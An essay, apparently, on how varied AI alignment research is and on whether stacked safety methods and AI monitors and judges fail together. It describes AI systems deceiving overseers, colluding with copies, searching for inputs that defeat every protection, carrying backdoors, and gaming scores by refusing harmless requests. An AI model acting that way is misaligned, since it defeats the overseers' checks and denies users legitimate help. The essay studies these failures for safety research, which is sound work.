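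Every successful field recruits people in a similar way, and Kuhn thought that shared training made normal science possible. To show that such training has misled alignment researchers, a critic would also have to identify a mistake that outsiders avoided. The study is better evidence of how a shared assumption could spread than of whether any particular assumption is false.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a broader field. Publications have increased since 2016, and many deal with practical faults in current systems, such as vulnerability to misleading inputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that people who equate AI safety with preventing human extinction may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. On this view, the single paradigm dominates only one well-known community within a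 varied field.

But the field's parts may have little contact with one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares AI safety with AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Some ethics researchers complain that work on speculative disasters takes money and talent away from harms that are already happening. Some safety researchers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

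Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary. About 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms and fewer than 10 per cent used both. When they sorted the authors in the same way, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. Given the sizes of the groups, that figure would have been about half if people had chosen their co-authors at random. More than 85 per cent of the connections between the two groups came from 5 per cent of the papers.

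The division is less complete than the 83 per cent suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used both kinds of vocabulary. If we leave out every collaboration with one of these mixed authors, the percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for the two groups and for the whole network are exactly consistent. The 83 per cent therefore seems to describe only the other half of the authors. However, conference papers leave out the forums where much alignment research appears, and people there may be more isolated from ethics research.

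### Where the field is varied and where it is uniform

Alignment researchers use varied methods, including mathematical proofs, training experiments and attempts to trick chatbots. They also pursue dozens of approaches, some of which contradict each other. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, the largest approach, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that it will be hard for a model to deceive people on its first attempt. Researchers on AI control, by contrast, plan for models that do deceive people. Some researchers therefore reject central assumptions of the largest approach, which one would not expect in a field with a single paradigm.

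Researchers also disagree about what "aligned" means in practice. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents the view that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. One of its measures is how well models follow their developers' written specifications. A specialist in agent foundations might not count this as progress, because a model that behaved well only during tests would get the same scores. An ethics researcher might ask who wrote the specification. Researchers who cannot agree on whether their problem is shrinking do not yet share a paradigm in Kuhn's wide sense, so "preparadigmatic" is a fair description of the field as a whole.

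The researchers who do experiments have much more in common, since nearly all of them study language models. Their results will be most useful if the first dangerous AI systems resemble these models. *AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial that accompanies Arb Research's review, notes that informed people disagree about whether language models will lead to artificial general intelligence. If another kind of system overtakes language models, researchers may have to rebuild many of their tools. One small group on Arb Research's list is preparing for AI that runs on very different hardware, on which it expects probes and similar methods to stop working.

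Complaints of a monoculture are most convincing when they are about the field's concentration on language models. If language models turn out to be the systems that matter, this concentration will have been an efficient use of a small number of researchers. If not, few researchers could offer an alternative. Guaranteed-safe AI may have a few dozen people working on it, but most of the theoretical agendas have ten or fewer.

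## Would different alignment methods fail together?

AI companies can combine several alignment methods. If they train a model on human feedback, monitor its reasoning and filter its output, a dangerous answer gets through only if all three fail. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Operators of nuclear power plants, for example, try to prevent accidents but also have surveillance systems and emergency plans in case prevention fails.

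*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) reports that alignment researchers used to look for a single solution but now increasingly favour defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. Dung and Mai agree with the change because no known method is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe by itself. They add that the value of defence in depth depends on whether the methods fail under the same conditions, just as triangulation depends on methods having different errors.

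### How much does stacking protections help?

Dung and Mai compare one protection that fails with probability 0.1 squared, or 0.01, with ten weaker ones that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, the same as for one weak protection and ten times that of the stronger one.

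A simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose there is a probability c that some common cause makes all n protections succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. If each fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is

c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ

With ten protections, a p of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of a common cause (c = 0.01), the probability of total failure is about 0.001. This is about ten million times the probability under full independence.

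| Protections, each failing with probability 0.1 | All fail if c = 0 | All fail if c = 0.01 | All fail if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The second and third protections help a great deal in every column, but if there is any common cause of failure, later ones soon stop helping because the risk cannot fall below c·p. A developer who already has five protections would do better to look for one that the common cause doesn't affect than to add five more of the same kind.

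Testing may not reveal joint failures. If all ten protections fail together once in a thousand times, testers who run 500 trials have about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. The formula also assumes that failures occur by chance, but an attacker, or a model trying to escape supervision, can search for the rare inputs that defeat every protection at once.

### Seven methods and seven conditions

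Nobody knows the value of c for alignment methods, but Dung and Mai looked for possible common causes across seven methods. Five are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate and Scientist AI. The sixth is representation engineering, an interpretability method in which researchers find the internal signals that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The seventh is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process.

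Dung and Mai asked whether each method might fail under seven conditions:

1. Making a system safe costs too much. They call this cost a "safety tax", and it usually consists of lower performance. Building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would be safe, for instance, but few developers would agree to it.
2. AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities suddenly jump.
3. Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
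4. AI systems that are supposed to check one another collude.
5. Emergent misalignment occurs, as it did in the insecure-code experiment.
6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Systems behave well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

In this table of their ratings, ✗ means the method may fail under the condition, ✓ means it should hold, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

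| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High cost | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 2. Extreme or sudden capability | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| 3. Early deception | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4. Collusion | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| 5. Emergent misalignment | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
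| 6. Work that is hard to judge | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7. Dangerous generalisation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

The columns for the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are nearly the same because the methods work in nearly the same way. In each, developers train a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text to do what a supervisor approves of. This goes wrong if the supervisor can't recognise good work, if the model only pretends to have learned what it was taught, or if what it learned doesn't carry over to new situations. Human feedback avoids collusion because its supervisors are people. But by these ratings, a company that adds the other two methods to human feedback is still exposed to all five conditions that threaten human feedback.

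Debate and representation engineering have almost opposite weaknesses. Debate could expose deception, but a person still has to follow the argument, and the two debaters might collude. Representation engineering needs neither a judge who understands the work nor a second AI system. It might also prevent emergent misalignment, which other researchers have traced to internal signals for "evil" characters that models learn from text. However, a model that became deceptive before researchers examined it might be able to mislead them. For example, training it to have honest-looking signals might teach it to hide its deception better. According to the table, this kind of early deception is the only condition that threatens both methods.

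Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on combining the two. They know of no state-of-the-art system that uses debate in its training, so the most promising pair in the table is untested. Feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easier to combine, since developers can apply all three to a model that already has most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process.

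Dung and Mai also see value in methods that developers keep in reserve. If models began to resist being switched off, for instance, it would help developers to have another training method ready. This benefit is different from that of stacking and relates to recovery, which is one part of fragility.

### How far can we trust the ratings?

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. A cross means only a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could be 2 per cent or 90 per cent. The conditions are also unweighted, so counting crosses can mislead. A method that fails under either of two independent conditions, each 30 per cent likely, has a 51 per cent chance of failing, while one that fails under any of five independent conditions, each 5 per cent likely, has a 23 per cent chance.

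The paper's text contradicts its table in some places. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table gives it a tick for both. They call extreme capability a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark. The same discrepancies appear in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version.

These discrepancies affect Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions. According to the text, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. They also say in their discussion that representation engineering is prone to deception but not to dangerous generalisation, although the table and the detailed analysis list it as prone to both. The case for combining representation engineering with debate is therefore slightly weaker than the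 discussion suggests.

A more serious problem is that the conditions may not be independent. A system that is only pretending to be aligned has a reason to collude with a copy of itself. Suppose that deception defeats representation engineering, collusion defeats debate, and each has a probability of 0.1. If the two are independent, both methods fail with probability 0.01. If deceptive systems always collude, that probability is 0.1, and the second method gives no extra protection. Two methods with crosses in different rows of the table can therefore still fail together if those conditions have the same cause.

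Cost also differs from the other conditions. A second method can make up for one that a deceptive system has fooled, but it adds to the total cost. If developers drop debate because of the expense, they are left with only representation engineering and its weaknesses.

The analysis also covers only methods that try to make the system itself safe. It leaves out monitoring, testing and AI control, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they work differently. Companies already rely on several of these, so we can't use the table to estimate how likely their actual combinations of methods are to fail.

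A few experiments have tested directly for shared failures. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied models with a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against hostile inputs could all fail to remove the misbehaviour, even in combination. Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024) examined "unlearning", which its developers had proposed as an additional safeguard to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The team found that it worked much like training the model to refuse dangerous requests. These results support Dung and Mai's concern better than their ratings do, because the researchers observed methods failing together or working alike.

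### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and many monitors use one AI system to supervise another. If both systems make the same mistake, it can go undetected. Using models from different companies may not solve this problem, because the companies use similar designs, training methods and data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more choices per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models,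 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this does to supervision. They started from an existing measure of shared mistakes:

similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

Here two models match on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will match on 82 per cent of questions, since both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually match on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

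They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which don't need a judge, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

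In tests with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, the stronger model also gained more from weak-to-strong training when the weaker one had made different mistakes. This makes sense, because a supervisor can't fill gaps that it shares with its student. The experiments show a correlation but don't establish cause and effect. Goel and colleagues note that doing so would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

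Their comparison of 130 models also found, as Kim and colleagues had, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Higher capability may therefore be a common cause of the kind the formula describes, because it makes a model's work harder for people to check and makes AI supervisors more likely to share the model's blind spots. It may also weaken monitoring. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as models become more intelligent.

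### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two models gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones right. If their errors are independent on each question, the models will still both be right or both be wrong on 66 per cent of the test, on average. The expected figure calculated from their average accuracy of 70 per cent alone is 58 per cent, so comparing the two figures makes the models look more alike than they are.

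*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kinds of data used in both earlier studies with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That does not show that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot counts as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed related. The similarity appeared only after they added models from other companies, which got different questions right. They also proved that a complicated enough account of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement.

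For the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues had found 60 per cent agreement, Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations. On the larger and more varied leaderboard, the models formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them and how, more than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so Kohli could estimate its difficulty independently of the models, from how much the people disagreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about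 94 per cent for equally accurate models with independent errors. Difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of that gap.

A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

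Kohli's result is strong evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Its weakness is that the correct answer was whatever most of the hundred people chose, and on many items the people were divided. Nine models that all side with a large minority may have read the sentence reasonably.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time on a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison that included three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed this.

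These judges made only about thirty errors each, so the estimate is imprecise. Some of those errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all disagree with the key wherever it is wrong.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also found little benefit from using models with different origins. Pairs with separate training histories agreed on their errors 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for pairs with a shared history. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a company had an effect, but it was small compared with the overall level of agreement. Using judges from several companies therefore seems to do little to make them independent.

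The cause of overlapping failures matters less for safety than for measuring similarity. If three monitors all miss an attack, the harm is the same whether they share a blind spot or the attack was hard to detect. But the cause affects the remedy, because a developer can deal with a shared blind spot by adding a monitor that doesn't have it, but needs a better monitor if the attack is hard for all monitors to detect.

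Shared mistakes are also more dangerous in training than in a single test. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors that differ between them but cannot reveal an error they all make. Training on those scores may therefore teach a model to exploit the errors that remain.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. The errors of a leading commercial model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the main dataset, however, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group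 did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. AI control researchers face the same trade-off when they use a weaker, more trustworthy model to check a stronger one, because the weaker model is less likely to share the stronger one's mistakes but makes more of its own.

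## Should alignment research spread its effort, and what happened when people tried?

Developers can only combine methods that already exist, so today's research determines which protections will be available later. Some alignment researchers have argued for years that the field should deliberately cover more approaches. Several organisations have tried to broaden it in this way, with mixed results.

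### The case for spreading

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Victoria Krakovna argued that safety researchers should collectively cover the plausible assumptions about future AI. Nobody knew how advanced systems would work, and much of the research would be useful only if its assumptions about them were true. If teams worked from different assumptions, it was more likely that some team would be right. On this view, a project can deserve support because it relies on a reasonable assumption that no other team is exploring, even if most people doubt that assumption. Krakovna's example was the mathematical work at Yudkowsky's institute.

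She compared research groups by how closely they expected future systems to resemble current ones. She also asked whether developers should define a concept such as harm explicitly or let a system learn it from people, and whether a system made of separate parts would be safer than a single agent. Combining explicit and learned concepts could provide some redundancy. For example, developers could specify that people need breathable air and also train the system to avoid harm in general. Polluting the air would then break both rules, so the system might still avoid it if one rule were wrong.

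Nine years later, some of these approaches have proved useful. One of her examples of learning from people was an experiment that used human preferences to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Training on human preferences is now the main way of aligning chatbots. She also thought too few people were studying systems in which some parts check others, and companies now use one model to monitor another. But she did not mention systems trained mainly to predict text, which most alignment researchers now study. Her omission shows that spreading effort over the assumptions people have thought of can still miss the most important one.

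In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi suggests that researchers learn less and less from looking at a problem from the same angle, so ten copies of the best researcher would be worth less than ten people who notice different things. This fits his criterion that several approaches are worth having when the evidence is in more than one place. A reader replied that nearly everyone in the field assumes alignment is possible, and that a few people should try to prove that it isn't.

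AE Studio, a software company that runs its own alignment research, compares working on neglected approaches to taking many shots on goal. Each approach may have only a small chance of success, but trying many makes it much more likely that at least one will work. The company's *AE and AI Alignment* describes a survey in which alignment researchers said that current research does not adequately cover the plausible approaches. AE Studio has a stake in this conclusion, and people who agree with it may still disagree about what is missing.

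The number of approaches matters less than whether they are independent. If thirty approaches each have an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 45 per cent. Suppose instead that they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true, each has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. Each approach still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 10 per cent. Covering different assumptions, as Krakovna advises, is therefore better than simply adding approaches.

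### The case for concentrating

Many alignment researchers expect very capable AI within a few years. A new approach may take longer than that to produce anything useful, while people who join an established one can contribute within months. But a short deadline also leaves no time to start a second approach after the first fails, so somebody has to be working on it already. As in the models of divided effort, whether to spread effort depends on whether the second approach could produce useful results in time with the people available. This favours neglected ideas that a small team can test quickly over those that need a decade of theory.

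Researchers outside the large AI companies often can't train the most advanced models or examine their internal signals. An approach that requires this can progress only if one of those companies takes an interest. Theorists don't need the models, though, and many experiments work on small, freely available ones. Funders can also supply computing power. But few people outside the companies can check whether a result from a small model holds for the largest ones.

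The shortage of skilled people is harder to answer. Interpretability, for example, offers newcomers open problems, software and experienced supervisors. Someone starting a new approach has none of these and may spend years working alone. But Arb Research estimates that the largest approach has more than 500 people. Moving ten of them to a theoretical agenda would hardly slow the largest approach, and in most cases would at least double the agenda's staff. Not everyone who trains chatbots would be good at theory, but funders can also recruit mathematicians or economists who would never have joined the largest approach.

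Researchers may also converge for good reasons. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, observed that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started in very different places and ended up working on basically the same problem: how people come to divide the world into the concepts they use. If capable people keep arriving at one problem, it may be the right one, and asking them to diversify would waste their time. However, all three wrote for the same online forum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked in isolation. Researchers who agree on a problem can also still try different ways of solving it.

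Shimi himself provides another reason for caution. In ordinary science, people who drift towards easier problems may still discover something useful. But he points out in *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* that alignment researchers have to solve a particular problem, and papers on related ideas won't be enough. He therefore recommends variety in approaches and in ways of making the problem precise, but mostly not in the problem itself. A funder could apply this by asking applicants how their success would help with the central problem. But researchers disagree about what that problem is, and an applicant who writes well can connect almost any project to it.

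### Refine

In 2022 Shimi tried to produce more varied approaches to alignment by running Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture that paid five people to develop their own ideas. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people do alignment research, then ten weeks writing up ideas and getting feedback. Shimi acted as a general mentor so that the participants would not simply adopt the views of an expert on one approach.

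He wanted them to become researchers with radically different agendas. None of the five did, according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two had projects that were not very different from established approaches, and a third was still working out a project. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment. The participants still published about 25 posts on the field's main research forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme.

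Shimi thought he had not targeted his recruiting carefully enough. He had advertised in online groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants had a lot in common, and a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to apply. He also thought he should have tried harder to find people who could already generate their own ideas and cope with working independently. He wished he had started by having participants look for holes in existing models of alignment.

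He decided not to run it again, partly because doing it properly would take more work and partly because SERI MATS, another training programme, was already producing more researchers of this kind. He had also come to doubt the goal, because he thought training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone without a plan, but he thought he had a promising plan.

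Five people are too few to show that such programmes don't work. If each had a 30 per cent chance of developing a radically different agenda, there would be a 17 per cent chance that none did. Shimi also judged the results within weeks, and about a year later two of the five had helped to found research groups with unusual agendas. Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal, which worked on agent foundations, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematical statistics to study how neural networks develop during training. They might have done this without Refine, but their later work makes the programme look less like a failure. Shimi's point about recruitment is more useful than his score, because organisers who look for unusual ideas through the usual channels will mostly attract the same kinds of applicants as other programmes.

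### AE Studio's experiments

AE Studio gives researchers with overlooked ideas engineers, managers and computing power so they can quickly find out which ideas work. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that AE Studio has about 15 full-time staff working on alignment. They look for methods that would make a model more capable as well as safer, because developers would then want to keep the methods. Such methods would avoid what Dung and Mai call a safety tax.

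The company's best-known result is self-other overlap, a training method that Marc Carauleanu and colleagues published in 2024. Some neuroscientists link empathy to an overlap between how the brain represents oneself and how it represents other people. Carauleanu's team gave language models pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, then trained the models to make their internal signals for the two prompts more alike.

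In one test, a would-be burglar asked a model which room contained a valuable object. After the training, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights, and from 100 per cent to 9.3 and 2.7 per cent in two larger models.

These effects are large for a method that takes few resources and that few others were studying. It is less clear that the models became safer. Many people would think it right to lie to a burglar, and a model that always tells burglars the truth could be easier to misuse. The experiment also used ordinary language models, so it added a new idea to the field without covering a new assumption about what future AI will be like.

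### Public grants and independent grantmakers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried to widen the field by paying people from other disciplines to join it. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of more than £15 million. By February 2026, according to the UK government, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first 60 grants had gone to projects in eight countries.

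The UK government's *The Alignment Project* invited contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The funded work includes mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One grant supports Bengio's Scientist AI. Arb Research counted at most ten people working on it. A second round of grants was due to open in the summer.

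The project had more than 13 applicants for every grant, so a lack of interested people does not seem to be keeping the field narrow, although some proposals were probably weak. The project also deals with part of the access problem, because Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic agreed to supply computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It is too early to judge the research. Economists and mathematicians may bring new methods, but if most of them apply these to language models, the field will be no better prepared for a different kind of AI.

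In 2026 some effective altruists expected private donors to give billions of dollars more to AI safety, partly because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They worried that a few large funders would overlook good ideas that did not fit their usual criteria. One proposal was to give many independent grantmakers their own budgets, as the funding platform Manifund already does. Other proposals were to train grantmakers from unfamiliar backgrounds, and to fund projects without requiring a precise forecast of their results, then review the work after six to twelve months.

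Suppose each grantmaker has a 10 per cent chance of approving a proposal. With one grantmaker it will probably get nothing, but with twenty who decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. This helps good ideas that most people misjudge, but it helps dangerous ones just as much, so projects that could do serious harm would still need some common check. If the twenty grantmakers all think alike, the chance stays at 10 per cent, so whoever chooses them could repeat Refine's mistake by recruiting from a single community.

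### How one laboratory demoted a popular approach

A field that spreads its effort also has to move people away from approaches with disappointing results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved people away from sparse autoencoders, then one of the most popular tools in interpretability.

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of patterns:

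x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern, each f is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a fixed starting point. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many patterns at once, so most of the f's are zero for any piece of text. Researchers hoped each pattern would match a concept people could recognise, such as flattery or a particular city.

Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's internal signals from a few patterns and by whether people could understand those patterns. Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the tools helped with a practical task. They built detectors for harmful requests and tested them on requests unlike those in the training data. Simple probes that used the model's signals directly were almost perfect. Detectors that used an autoencoder's patterns did distinctly worse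 on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, having found them fairly helpful for spotting faults in datasets. It turned to other questions, such as how a model changes during further training and how to interpret models that reason in writing. In December 2025 it described a broader shift from trying to understand networks completely to solving practical safety problems. The effort therefore stayed within interpretability, and none of it clearly went to the theoretical agendas.

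Comparison with an older, simpler method had revealed a weakness that the usual measurements missed. This gives some support to Feyerabend's view that rivals help to expose faults, although researchers needed only an easy comparison, not a rival theory. The test also suited probes, because researchers already knew what a harmful request was and had labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding things that nobody knows to look for. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that three of four teams had discovered a model's hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

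Not all other researchers followed DeepMind. Arb Research estimated that, in the year to November 2025, 50 to 100 people were still working on separating a network's signals into concepts. Their work means the field has lost little if DeepMind's team was wrong, though some of them might be more useful elsewhere if it was right.

### Will AI researchers widen the search?

AI systems can now do some alignment research. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Agents like these could test ideas that no human has time for, or they could all pursue the same few ideas.

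Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some evidence for both. Working with Anthropic, they gave ten problems, one at a time, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The problems included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes, and posted the result on a shared forum. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

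On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

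The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the problems, each working for up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. But the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for humans, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

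The agents tried a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research, which all the agents working on a problem had read in the same summary. The researchers also sorted the methods for each problem into seven to ten families and measured how evenly the agents used them, from 0 for a single family to 1 for equal use of all. The average stayed near 0.5, which with eight families is roughly as varied as using three equally and none of the others.

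More varied searches did not get better scores. The agents made about four-fifths of their gains in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues describe as the exploratory phase, but on average their methods were only slightly more varied in that phase than afterward. These runs therefore can't show what a much wider search would have found.

In another experiment, on sycophancy and power seeking, additional agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so by this measure even the ordinary agents were at least as original as people. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the target benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did much better on power seeking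 but worse on sycophancy. The experiment covered only two problems, but it suggests that people who run such agents can make them search more widely without losing much performance.

Limiting communication looked less promising. On sycophancy, agents without the shared forum achieved 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3 per cent for those with it. Zollman's model might suggest the opposite, but each figure comes from a single run. The agents could also measure their progress every half hour, so they were less likely to be misled for long.

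Agents that search this hard may also raise the score in ways nobody wants. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best acceptable method got 22. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and included a check for it, which 69 of the 73 rejected models failed. If the agents had found a harmful side effect that nobody had thought to check for, they could have exploited it in the same way.

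Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, especially on questions whose answers people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly for this reason. But Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and approved the code, so it may have overlooked the same problems as a reviewer that it did as a researcher.

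The agents may affect variety most by being able to work on only some approaches. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training, and they paid their human researchers $150. At that price, a funder can afford to test hundreds of ways to train a model. But an agent can't run a half-hour benchmark to find out whether a theory of corrigibility is right. Research will probably grow fastest on the approaches that agents can test, much as scientists who adopted AI tools concentrated on subjects with plenty of data. Funders who want to prevent this could spend some of the savings on human researchers whose work is harder to score.
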